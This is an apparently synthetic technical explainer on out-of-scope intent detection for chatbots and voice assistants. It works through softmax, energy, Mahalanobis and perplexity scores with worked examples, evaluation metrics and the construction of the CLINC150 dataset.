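# Out-of-scope intent detection: how text classifiers handle requests that resemble the ones they support

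## The task: recognizing a request the system does not support

Out-of-scope intent detection is the task of recognizing when a user asks a dialogue system for something it cannot do. Banking chatbots, voice assistants and automated telephone lines often work from a fixed list of intents, which are actions a user may want, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. An intent classifier assigns each request to one intent on the list. Requests that belong to a listed intent are called in-scope queries, and all others are out-of-scope queries. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call out-of-scope queries inevitable because most users do not fully know what a system can do. Detecting these queries keeps the system from performing the wrong action and shows developers what to build next.

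Suppose a banking assistant supports only three intents: checking a balance, reporting a lost card, and paying a bill. One customer types "what is my balance", which the assistant supports. Another asks "will it rain tomorrow", which has nothing to do with banking. A third types "warn me when my balance is low". Many banks send such alerts, but this assistant cannot set one up.

### From text to action

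*Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual pipeline. An encoder, a pretrained language model such as BERT, turns the text into an embedding h, a vector of 768 numbers. A final layer with learned parameters W and b computes Wh + b, which gives one raw number, called a logit, for each intent. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to 1, by the rule p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The largest is the maximum softmax probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed as a simple baseline score for spotting unfamiliar inputs. If this probability exceeds a threshold δ, the assistant acts on the most probable intent. Otherwise it gives a fallback reply such as "I can't help with that."

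With invented logits and a threshold of 0.7, the three customers fare as follows.

| Request | Logits (balance, lost card, bill) | Maximum softmax probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| what is my balance | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.99 | shows the balance |
| will it rain tomorrow | 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.49 | fallback reply |
| warn me when my balance is low | 3.5, 0.5, 1.0 | 0.88 | shows the balance |

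The third response is an error, and an awkward one, since the customer may come away thinking that the alert is on.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 10 from each logit in the first row leaves the probability at 0.99. A high probability therefore means that one intent fits much better than the other two, though it may still fit badly. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that an image classifier for handwritten digits, given random noise, assigned its top class an average probability of 91%. They concluded that this probability is a poor direct measure of confidence. But they also found that it tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs than for correctly classified ones, which is enough for a threshold to work. Two common alternatives in the literature are the energy score, which uses the logits before softmax normalizes them, and the Mahalanobis distance,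 which measures how far an embedding lies from the training examples of the nearest intent.

### Two ways of being near

The rain question is a far out-of-scope query. The alert request is a near one because it shares both the words "my balance" and the topic of banking with a supported intent. A query can also share the wording without the topic, as in "How do I keep my balance on a bike", or the topic with almost none of the wording, as in "I want to apply for a mortgage".

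*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023), a paper on IBM's commercial platform for virtual assistants, describes an assistant that sells mobile phones and has "galaxy" on its list of product names. The paper gives two out-of-scope examples that contain this word. The first is a sentence about a galaxy as a collection of gas, dust and stars, which is unrelated to phones. The second is a question about the latest model in the Galaxy series, which is about phones, but the assistant has no intent for it.

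Zhang and colleagues divide out-of-scope requests by topic. They call a request for an unsupported banking service "in-domain out-of-scope" and a request to a banking system for an online TV show "out-of-domain out-of-scope". *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) mentions an example of the first kind from public administration, in which a citizen asks the wrong office to renew a document, using language that would be legitimate at the right one.

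A classifier that relies on keywords should have trouble with the bicycle request, whereas one that mainly represents subject matter should have more trouble with the mortgage request. Results on a test set made up mostly of one kind are therefore little guide to performance on the other. How close a request is to the supported ones also depends on the list of intents, and the rain question would be in scope for an assistant that gives forecasts.

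### New meanings and new wordings

A supported request can be worded in a way the classifier has not seen before. Suppose that every training example for the balance intent contains the word "balance", and a customer types "how much have I got left". The correct label is still the balance intent. Researchers call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), differs between training and use, but the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. The alert request is a case of semantic shift, in which the meaning relevant to the task has changed and no existing label is correct.

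*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) splits the representation of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features such as style or genre, which do not. Semantic shift is a change in the semantic features, and background shift is a change in the background features. Real inputs often show both, so the paper classifies an example by whichever shift dominates.

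According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a model should make no prediction under semantic shift, because the right answer is not among its labels. Under covariate shift, the right answer is among the labels, so the customer who asks how much is left should get the balance. Arora, Huang and He likewise suggest that adapting the model may be better than detection when the shift is mostly in the background. They make an exception for fields such as healthcare, where a wrong prediction can be so harmful that it can be sensible to abstain on anything unusual.

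Detectors can mistake a supported request in unfamiliar wording for an unsupported one. Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Benchmarking the Covariate Shift Robustness of Open-world Intent Classification Approaches*, trained classifiers on 14 intents from one dataset, then tested them on requests for the same intents from other datasets. The out-of-scope test queries stayed the same, but the accuracy of a detector based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 95.2% to 86.9%. In one run, the classifier got 2 of 30 reworded requests for the date wrong when it had to choose an intent, and 24 wrong when it could also reject requests. Most of the errors therefore came from rejecting requests whose intent it could identify. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that image detectors also tend to mistake familiar classes in a new style for new classes.

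### Three designs

Larson and colleagues compared three ways to build the rejection step, and later systems are largely variations on them.

The first approach adds a "none of these" class. The banking assistant would get a fourth logit, and developers would train it on examples of requests to refuse. Those examples have to represent everything the assistant cannot do, and the classifier may learn to recognize only requests like them. Qian and colleagues trained a classifier of this type on out-of-scope examples that came almost entirely from the same topics as the supported intents. On average across their datasets, it rejected 92.8% of the same-topic out-of-scope test queries but only 32.7% of those on other subjects. It did better on the same-topic queries, which are usually harder, because they came from the same intents as the out-of-scope training examples. A large language model can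 use such a class without any examples. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), the prompt lists the possible intents and defines an out-of-scope label beside them.

The second design is the threshold described above. It works with any classifier that outputs a probability and can be trained without out-of-scope examples, although developers usually want some for choosing δ. It can fail when two supported intents overlap. Qian and colleagues imagine a system with one intent for reaching an agent and another for retirement accounts, and a customer who wants to talk to an assistant about a retirement account. The probability splits between the two intents, so the maximum drops and the system refuses a request it supports.

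Finally, developers can place a separate in-or-out classifier in front of the intent classifier. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (2026) describes a recent system in which a gate rejects or admits the request, a router picks the broad domain, and an expert model picks the intent within it. The gate has a simpler job than a full classifier, but the later stages cannot recover a request it wrongly rejects. Qian and colleagues reduce this problem by using the first stage to adjust the intent classifier's confidence. Their system measures the distance from the request to the nearest training example and lowers the confidence accordingly before applying a threshold. It rejected 80.8% of the same-topic queries and 71.4% of those on other subjects, a much more even result than the extra class gave.

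### Counting errors

*Agentic Clustering* (2026) gives counts for the usual measures. Its classifier, which had an "Out of scope" category, sorted 5,500 queries from CLINC150, a public benchmark with 150 intents.

| | Sent to "Out of scope" | Sent to some other category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope queries | 891 | 109 | 1,000 |
| In-scope queries | 96 | 4,404 | 4,500 |

Out-of-scope recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the system rejects, here 891 / 1,000, or 89.1%. Out-of-scope precision is the share of rejections that were correct, here 891 / (891 + 96), or 90.3%. In-scope accuracy is the share of in-scope queries assigned to the correct intent, and Zhang and colleagues count a wrongly rejected query as an error. Here it can be at most 4,404 / 4,500, or 97.9%, and it is lower if the system assigned any of the 4,404 accepted queries to the wrong intent. Accuracy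 at separating in-scope from out-of-scope queries is (891 + 4,404) / 5,500, or 96.3%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that never rejected anything would score 81.8%.

Precision depends heavily on the make-up of the test set. *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques* (Khosla and Gangadharaiah, 2022) compares several test sets, including one in which 1,000 of 5,500 queries are out of scope and another in which 1,350 of 1,850 are. Suppose the classifier above kept the same error rates on both of these, and also on a stream in which out-of-scope queries are rare.

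| Out-of-scope queries | In-scope queries | Out-of-scope share | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,500 | 2% | 89.1% | 48.1% |
| 1,000 | 4,500 | 18% | 89.1% | 90.3% |
| 1,350 | 500 | 73% | 89.1% | 99.1% |

In the top row, more than half of all rejections are mistakes, though the classifier is no worse there. Recall avoids this problem, but it depends on the mix of near and far queries. A detector that rejects 95% of far queries and 60% of near ones has a recall of 91.5% if a tenth of the out-of-scope queries are near, and 77.5% if half are.

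Unlike these figures, which all assume a threshold, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't need one. It equals the chance that a random in-scope query is ranked as more in-scope than a random out-of-scope query. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose four in-scope queries score 0.99, 0.97, 0.91 and 0.70, the balance alert scores 0.88 and the rain question scores 0.49. Seven of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.875. It is 1 for the rain question alone and 0.75 for the alert alone, a difference that isn't visible in the pooled figure. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that swapping the positive and negative classes leaves AUROC unchanged.

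A deployed system still needs a threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee a good threshold. Khosla and Gangadharaiah tested a score based on cosine similarity between embeddings, which reached an AUROC of 97.4% on the CLINC150 data. When they chose the threshold on the same validation queries they had used to tune the classifier, accuracy on the test set was 52.3%. When they set aside some validation queries for choosing the threshold, accuracy was 91.8%, with the same AUROC.

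FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the positive class, but papers differ on which class is positive. Qian and colleagues treat in-scope queries as positive, so a false positive is an out-of-scope query that the system accepts. In their tests, a threshold on the classifier's top confidence accepted 44% of out-of-scope queries, averaged over their datasets. Arora, Huang and He instead fix the detection of out-of-distribution texts at 95% and report the share of ordinary texts that the detector flags. The two conventions can give very different numbers for the same detector. For example, if 95 of 100 in-scope queries score above 0.7 and 40 score above 0.95, while 20 of 100 out-of-scope queries score above 0.7 and 5 score above 0.95, then the first convention sets the threshold at 0.7 and gives an FPR95 of 20%, and the second sets it at 0.95 and gives 60%.

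### What each error costs

Larson and colleagues regard accepting an out-of-scope query as the worse mistake because the user gets a completely wrong response, whereas an unnecessary fallback only prompts the user to try again or explains what the system covers. They report out-of-scope recall for this reason. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) rank the errors similarly for a smartwatch assistant whose users are mostly between 60 and 90 years old. They argue that a wrong or intrusive action can lose the user's trust, while a needless clarification adds a turn to the conversation.

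Rejecting a supported request can still be the more common error, even if it is the less serious one. That assistant fell back on 6–7% of all requests. Among 3,030 distinct utterances that triggered a fallback, 24% were clear requests for something the assistant could do, and 3.4% were clear requests for something it could not. Most of the rest were accidental recordings. The collection contains only rejected utterances, so it does not show how many unsupported requests the assistant wrongly accepted. For a business, a needless fallback may also send the conversation to a paid employee. Qian and colleagues note that companies judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations it does not pass to a human agent for quality reasons.

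Suppose a wrong action does harm C_w, a needless fallback does harm C_f, and a request is out of scope with probability q. Rejecting the request then does less expected harm whenever q exceeds C_f / (C_w + C_f). If a wrong action is nine times as harmful, the assistant should reject whenever q is above 10%. The maximum softmax probability does not supply q, so developers tune δ on data instead. Zhang and colleagues choose the value that maximizes the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall. That rule gives a percentage point of each the same weight, but in the stream with 100 out-of-scope and 4,500 in-scope queries, a point of accuracy is 45 requests and a point of recall is one.

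The harm an error does also depends on the intent. Schneider and colleagues single out a missed emergency call as a highly damaging error. Acting on a misread request is usually worse than giving a fallback reply, but a fallback reply to someone who needs an ambulance is far worse than a call placed by mistake. Their assistant also offers word riddles, and it would make little sense to use the same threshold for riddles and emergency calls.

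## Theory and simulation: why a near query can get a normal score

A detector decides whether to reject a request by computing a score for it. The score may come from the classifier's logits, the position of the embedding, or the probability of the text. All three kinds of score can be normal for a near query, and small worked examples show why.

### Softmax compares the supported intents only with one another

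Suppose the banking assistant's classifier gives a request the logits (6, 1, 1). The top probability is exp(6) / (exp(6) + 2 exp(1)) = 403.4 / 408.9, or 0.99. A request with logits (1, 0.6, 0.4) has a top probability of 0.45, so at a threshold of 0.7 it gets the fallback reply. Subtracting 5 from each logit of the first request gives (1, −4, −4). The evidence for every intent is now much weaker, and the highest logit is the same as the rejected request's. The top probability is still 0.99, because subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

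This also limits how much of the embedding h can affect the result. For two intents i and j, log(p_i / p_j) = (w_i − w_j)·h + b_i − b_j, where w_i is the row of W for intent i, so h affects the probabilities only through the differences between rows. Three rows have at most two independent differences, so h can move any distance in the other 766 of its 768 dimensions without changing the probabilities. With 150 intents, the probabilities depend on at most 149 dimensions. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related "attenuation hypothesis" for image classifiers, in which the small weights a classifier learns suppress some features and discard information that would help to tell known classes from unknown ones.

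The embedding may also lack the necessary information. If every training example with the word "balance" belongs to one intent, a classifier can do well by reacting to that word, and training does not reward it for distinguishing "what is" from "warn me when". In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that this problem is built into detection with ordinary classifiers, because their training does not reward learning features that do not separate the known classes. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' embeddings almost entirely overlapped with the cats' embeddings, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the general pattern in which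 classifiers confidently mistake new categories for very similar known ones.

### The energy score

The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax divides out. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines the energy of an input with logits z_j as E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j), leaving out an optional temperature setting. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so detectors usually work with −E and reject a request when −E falls below a threshold.

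| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | −E |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1 | 0.99 | 6.01 |
| 1, −4, −4 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.45 | 1.80 |

The subtraction now lowers the score by exactly 5. Energy also works better when supported intents overlap. A request that fits two intents equally well, with logits (5, 5, 0), has a top probability of only 0.50, but its −E is 5.70, close to that of the clear request in the top row.

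The energy score helps less with near queries because −E is the log of a sum that includes the exponential of the largest logit. This means −E can never be smaller than that logit, and with K intents it can be larger by at most log K. If the words "my balance" raise the balance logit to 6, then −E is at least 6, whatever the rest of the request is about.

A less extreme near query can also be hard to separate from supported requests. With the logits invented earlier for the three customers, −E is 6.01 for the balance question, 3.62 for the balance alert and 1.72 for the question about rain, so a threshold of 4 correctly accepts the first and rejects the other two. But suppose the supported request "how much have I got left", which lacks the usual keyword, has logits (3, 1, 0.8). Its −E is 3.22, so any threshold that rejects the alert also rejects this request.

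Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that rarer inputs have higher energy. The usual training loss does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 10 to all the logits of one input and 3 to all those of another would change both energies but not the loss. Whether energy tracks familiarity therefore has to be tested. Liu and colleagues used a classifier of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with a threshold that kept 95% of familiar images. The detector accepted 33.0% of unfamiliar images with energy and 51.0% with softmax. AUROC differed much less, at 91.9% with energy and 90.9% with softmax. Most of the unfamiliar images, such as textures, house numbers and scenes, were far from the familiar ones.

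Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) applied the energy score to intent detection in *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning*. On CLINC150, with a recurrent network as the classifier, replacing the maximum softmax probability with energy raised out-of-scope recall from 41.4% to 68.1%, though the system still accepted about a third of the out-of-scope queries. In-scope accuracy also rose slightly.

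### Distance in 768 dimensions

Mahalanobis distance bypasses the logits and uses every dimension of the embedding. Developers average the training embeddings of each intent k to get a class mean μ_k. They then pool the deviations from these means into one covariance matrix, C = (1/N) Σ_i (h_i − μ_{y_i})(h_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ, where y_i is the intent of training example i. The squared distance from a new embedding h to intent k is

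M_k(h) = (h − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_k),

and the score is the smallest of these over all intents.

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) rewrite M_k(h) as a sum over the eigenvectors of C, Σ_d l_d² / λ_d, where l_d is how far h lies from the mean along direction d and λ_d is the variance of the training data in that direction. Each term is the square of that distance, measured in standard deviations, so every direction counts equally, including the many unrelated to whether the assistant supports the request.

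In an ideal case, an intent's in-scope embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution in 768 dimensions. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is then a sum of 768 terms that each average 1, so it averages 768, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39. If near queries differ from supported requests only by a shift of 3 standard deviations along one direction, the distance along that direction alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97. But the shift adds only 9 to the average squared distance, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 39, so the AUROC of the full distance is about 0.56.

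The shift would have to be about 10 standard deviations to bring the AUROC to 0.95. A far query is easier to detect because it is likely to be unusual in many ways at once. Ten directions with a shift of 3 standard deviations each would add 90 to the squared distance, giving an AUROC of about 0.94. Real embeddings are not Gaussian, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how a real detector will score.

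A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows the same dilution. They drew two known classes from Gaussians in 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 and means of −1 and +1 in one dimension and 0 in the rest. The unknown points had means of −3 and +3 in that one dimension, 8 standard deviations beyond the nearest known class, and a histogram of that dimension shows no overlap. But the shift adds only 64 to a squared distance of around 1,024, and the AUROC was 83.13%.

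### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues remove most of this noise with a subtraction. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training embeddings, ignoring the labels, with mean μ_0 and covariance C_0. The relative Mahalanobis distance is

R_k(h) = M_k(h) − M_0(h), where M_0(h) = (h − μ_0)ᵀ C_0⁻¹ (h − μ_0),

and the score is again the smallest value over all intents. The log of a Gaussian density is −½ times the squared distance plus a constant, so log p_k(h) − log p_0(h) equals −½ R_k(h) plus a constant. The score therefore measures how much better intent k accounts for the request than the training data as a whole does.

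The overall covariance C_0 equals C + B, where B is the covariance of the class means. In a direction where all the intents have the same mean, B is zero, so the two Gaussians agree and their terms cancel in the subtraction. This happens in 1,023 of the simulation's 1,024 dimensions. In the remaining one, the variance within a class is 0.0625 and the total variance is 1.0625. An unknown point at 3 scores 64 from the nearest class and 9 / 1.0625, or 8.5, from the overall Gaussian, a difference of 55.5. Known points average 1 on both, so their average difference is 0. The difference separated unknown points from known ones with an AUROC of 100%.

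The relative distance succeeded because the simulation's unknown classes differed from the known ones along the same direction that separates the known classes from each other. If the same shift of 8 standard deviations had been in any other dimension, it would have added 64 to both distances and cancelled out. The relative distance would then do no better than guessing, while the ordinary distance would keep its 83%. A request for a balance alert could easily be such a case. It differs from a balance question in asking for a notification, and if none of the three supported intents involves notifications, their means may not differ in that direction.

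The useful directions depend on what users will ask for, so choosing them by hand does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues call the unhelpful directions "irrelevant features" and distinguish them from "indistinguishable features", where known and unknown inputs overlap so much that no distance can separate them. With image embeddings, they found that the directions that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

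Ren and colleagues tested both distances on CLINC150 with BERT embeddings and found that the relative distance helped only before fine-tuning. At that stage, AUROC was 75.48% with the ordinary distance and 91.98% with the relative one. After fine-tuning on the supported intents, the scores were 97.92% and 97.62%. They conjecture that fine-tuning had already removed most of the features that don't separate the intents, leaving little for the relative distance to cancel.

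### Semantic and background features

A language model can provide another score, the estimated probability of a text, without any intent labels. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* compares this score with classifier confidence and uses a short derivation to predict when each should work. Let φ_s be the semantic features of a text x with label y, and φ_b its background features. By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y) p(y). If the two kinds of feature are independent, this product equals p(φ_b|y) p(φ_s|y) p(y). The background does not depend on the label, so p(φ_b|y) is the same for every y and drops out, leaving p(φ_s|y) p(y).

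For instance, suppose two intents are equally common, and a request's semantic features have probability 0.20 under one and 0.01 under the other. The classifier's confidence in the first intent should be 0.20 / 0.21, or about 0.95. If the request is in a style a thousand times rarer than usual, p(x), the probability of the text, falls by a factor of a thousand, but the confidence stays at 0.95. Confidence should therefore not change with background shift, while p(x) depends on both semantic and background features.

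Arora, Huang and He tested this in a simulation with 40 semantic and 160 background features. The two supported classes had means of +1 and −1 in the semantic features and 0 in the background ones, so the best classifier gives the background features a weight of zero. To simulate semantic shift, they varied how many semantic features the new points shared with the supported classes. When the new points shared none, confidence and density (here the exact probability of the point under the simulated distribution) both detected them almost perfectly. When they shared all 40, both methods did no better than chance. In between, confidence generally did better, because density, like Mahalanobis distance, also uses the 160 background features, which add only noise here. To simulate background shift, they moved the background means by increasing amounts. Density got better at detecting the new points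 as the shift grew, but confidence did not.

Near queries correspond to high overlap, where both methods are weakest. The simulation may even overstate how well confidence works in this region. With those means, the log-odds of the correct class average 80 for a supported point and 40 for a point that has half of the semantic features and averages 0 in the others. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is high for these two kinds of points. But when the log-odds are converted to probabilities, the lower one differs from 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small a difference for any practical threshold to detect.

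Even an exact density does not give the best possible detector. Li and colleagues point out that the probability of being out of scope depends on the ratio p(x|out of scope) / p(x), and a model of in-scope data supplies only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar points follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the true density of the familiar points as the score gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because points far to the left also have low density, although they are almost never unfamiliar. Ranking points by how far right they lie gives 0.92, but this requires knowing which side the unfamiliar points will be on.

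### Fourteen pairs of datasets

Arora, Huang and He then tested the prediction on real English text. They measured confidence by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa as a classifier and taking its maximum softmax probability. They measured density by fine-tuning GPT-2, a model of similar size, on the same texts and computing perplexity, which is exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})) for a text of T tokens. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probability to the text's tokens. Averaging over tokens is essential because total probability falls as a text gets longer. When long film reviews were the familiar data and single sentences from reviews were the unfamiliar data, total probability gave an AUROC close to 0.

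Two of the 14 pairs create a semantic shift by holding out some classes of a dataset. The other 12 keep the task but change the source of the text, which is mainly a background shift. Six cover sentiment in reviews, and six cover natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Confidence, AUROC (%) | Perplexity, AUROC (%) |
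|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 classes | News, other classes | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, other classes | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 66.2 | 97.9 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 82.6 | 96.9 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 85.9 | 98.9 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 61.8 | 86.6 |
| SNLI | RTE | 78.7 | 94.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 75.6 | 96.7 |
| RTE | SNLI | 45.1 | 81.2 |
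| RTE | MNLI | 55.5 | 81.4 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 56.1 | 75.7 |
| MNLI | RTE | 76.5 | 68.0 |

Confidence outperformed perplexity on both semantic pairs, while perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve background pairs. The exception is MNLI against RTE, where the number of labels also drops from three to two.

Low AUROCs for confidence often don't indicate a fault, because the classifier can remain accurate on the new data. A classifier trained on SST-2 reached 94.4% accuracy on Yelp reviews, slightly above its 93.8% on SST-2, so high confidence on those reviews was justified. The paper found the same pattern in 20 further pairs drawn from different genres of MNLI, where confidence had AUROCs between 45.3% and 59.2% but the classifiers' accuracies stayed above 80% in the new genre.

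Some of the high scores for perplexity reflect easy tests. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews 19, so length alone nearly separates them. Arora, Huang and He also trained a simple classifier on word counts from both familiar and unfamiliar texts. It scored at least 96.7% on every background pair but only 72.0% on the held-out news classes, which is lower than confidence scored without any training examples from those classes. The unfamiliar news stories evidently had much the same vocabulary as the familiar ones, which makes this pair the most like a set of near queries.

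The evidence on the semantic side is thin, with only two pairs, and the result for one of them depends on the measure. If the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar DBPedia texts, perplexity raises fewer false alarms than confidence. A controlled experiment gives some further support, since the AUROC of confidence rose as more news classes were moved from the familiar to the unfamiliar side.

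Chen and colleagues extended the comparison to energy and Mahalanobis distance, with four pairs of each kind. Their semantic pairs include two intent datasets, one of them CLINC150.

| Score | Background shift, mean AUROC (%) | Semantic shift, mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Energy | 64.9 | 78.6 |
| Perplexity | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, before fine-tuning | 93.3 | 74.2 |
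| Mahalanobis distance, after fine-tuning | 72.3 | 88.5 |

Wu and colleagues measured a large gain from energy with a recurrent network, but the gain nearly disappears in this table, where the classifier is RoBERTa. Fine-tuning makes Mahalanobis distance better at detecting semantic shift and worse at detecting background shift. To find out why, Chen and colleagues tested a model throughout fine-tuning on SST-2 to see whether its embeddings still encoded the length of a sentence and whether two adjacent words had been swapped. Both became harder to predict from the embeddings as training went on, and the model also became worse at detecting IMDB reviews. This loss of background information may help an assistant that should accept unusual wordings and reject new intents.

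### Small edits that defeat both methods

The derivation has little bearing on inputs that differ only slightly from familiar ones. Arora, Huang and He tested eight challenge sets that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses in classifiers. One consists of IMDB reviews that people edited as little as possible to reverse the sentiment. The others are sentence pairs for natural language inference, with MNLI as the familiar data.

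| Challenge set | Confidence, AUROC (%) | Perplexity, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally edited IMDB reviews | 63.7 | 53.5 |
| HANS (template sentences with high word overlap) | 55.0 | 98.3 |
| Added negation | 60.5 | 44.5 |
| Added repetitive text | 51.6 | 19.6 |
| Spelling errors | 57.7 | 43.9 |
| Added overlapping words | 61.7 | 42.4 |
| Antonyms | 55.3 | 4.5 |
| Numerical reasoning | 75.8 | 27.5 |

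No score in the table exceeds 64% except perplexity on HANS and confidence on numerical reasoning. Several of the perplexity scores are far below 50%, which means the language model assigned higher probability to the unfamiliar texts than to the familiar ones. The antonym pairs, for example, repeat a sentence with one word changed, and language models assign high probability to repetition.

The edited reviews most resemble near queries, because changing a few words alters their meaning but not their style or subject. Even the word-count classifier, which had examples of the edited reviews, reached only 77.5%. The comparison with intents is imperfect because an edited review is still positive or negative, so a classifier can label it correctly, while no label is correct for a balance alert.

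### When the background predicts the label

The derivation assumes that background features are independent of the label, which is harder to defend for near queries. In the three-intent assistant, the word "balance" predicts the label, so it is a semantic feature by the paper's definition. If the assistant also supported balance alerts and balance transfers, the word would be much less predictive of the user's intent and would behave more like a background feature. So whether a feature counts as semantic or background depends on the list of intents as well as on the text. Arora, Huang and He acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification, and they attribute some of the failures on challenge sets to features that predict the label in training but not in general.

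Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, drop the assumption. They divide inputs into invariant features, which are essential to the label, and environmental features, which only tend to occur with it. In their main example, the shape of a bird's beak is invariant and the water behind a waterbird is environmental. They prove that a classifier can make fewer errors by using both kinds of features than by using invariant features alone, so ordinary training does not discourage reliance on environmental features. They also prove that, for any confidence level, there are inputs with no relevant invariant features to which a classifier that uses both kinds assigns that level.

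A simplified version with one feature of each kind shows how easily an unfamiliar input can get a normal score. Suppose two classes are equally common, and both features average +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The log-odds of the first class are then 2 × (invariant + environmental). A typical member of that class has log-odds of 4 and gets a confidence of 0.98. An unfamiliar input with an invariant value of 0 and an ordinary environmental value of 1 has log-odds of 2 and gets 0.88. If its environmental value is 2.3, only 1.3 standard deviations above the class average, it gets 0.99.

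To test the effect, Ming and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, then showed it scenes of land and water that belonged to neither class. They used energy as the score and set the threshold to accept 95% of the bird images. As the share of training images in which the background matched the bird rose from 50% to 90%, the share of these scenes that the detector accepted rose from 59.9% to 74.4%. At 50%, the background carries no information about the bird, yet the detector still accepted far more of these scenes than of images with unrelated backgrounds (15% to 23%), so correlation in the training data explains only part of the difficulty. With Mahalanobis distance as the score and a match of 70%, the detector accepted 69.4% of the land and water scenes and 0.8% of the unrelated images.

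These scenes share only the background with the training images. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives an example closer to a near query, in which a classifier trained on images of dogs, wolves and foxes, mostly on grass, is given an image of a cat on grass. The background matches, and the cat looks somewhat like the known animals. A request for a balance alert likewise shares the word "balance" and part of its meaning with a supported request, since both concern the amount in an account. In the two-feature example, an input with half the usual invariant value and an ordinary environmental value has log-odds of 3 and a confidence of 0.95.

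## Queries collected to be out of scope: CLINC150

Simulations show how an out-of-scope query that resembles supported ones can get a normal score, but not how often this happens with requests people might make. In 2019 there was little data for measuring this. Larson and colleagues found no out-of-scope queries in the seven existing datasets of short queries they compared. Earlier tests had used classes held out of training, or texts from another dataset, as out-of-scope examples. Larson and colleagues instead paid crowd workers to write the queries. They did not name their dataset, which other researchers now call CLINC150.

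### How Larson and colleagues collected the queries

The dataset has 22,500 in-scope queries, 150 for each of 150 intents, across 10 domains that include banking, travel and cooking. To choose the intents, Larson and colleagues asked workers what they would say to an artificial assistant about a topic, then grouped the answers by hand. Other workers rephrased sample queries or responded to scenarios, such as "pretend you need to book a flight". Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. A team with a small budget could gather about as many training queries per intent.

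Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries were mistakes, written for one of the 150 intents but matching none of them. The rest were written in response to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries from any one prompt. The out-of-scope queries include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

Only about 69% of the queries that workers wrote for the out-of-scope prompts were out of scope. The rest matched one of the 150 intents, and identifying them required someone who knew all 150.

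All in-scope queries by one worker are in the same split, so a classifier cannot benefit at test time from seeing that worker's phrasing in training. The out-of-scope queries are split by prompt, with 100 queries for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. A classifier with an extra "none of these" class therefore has to reject queries from prompts it did not see in training.

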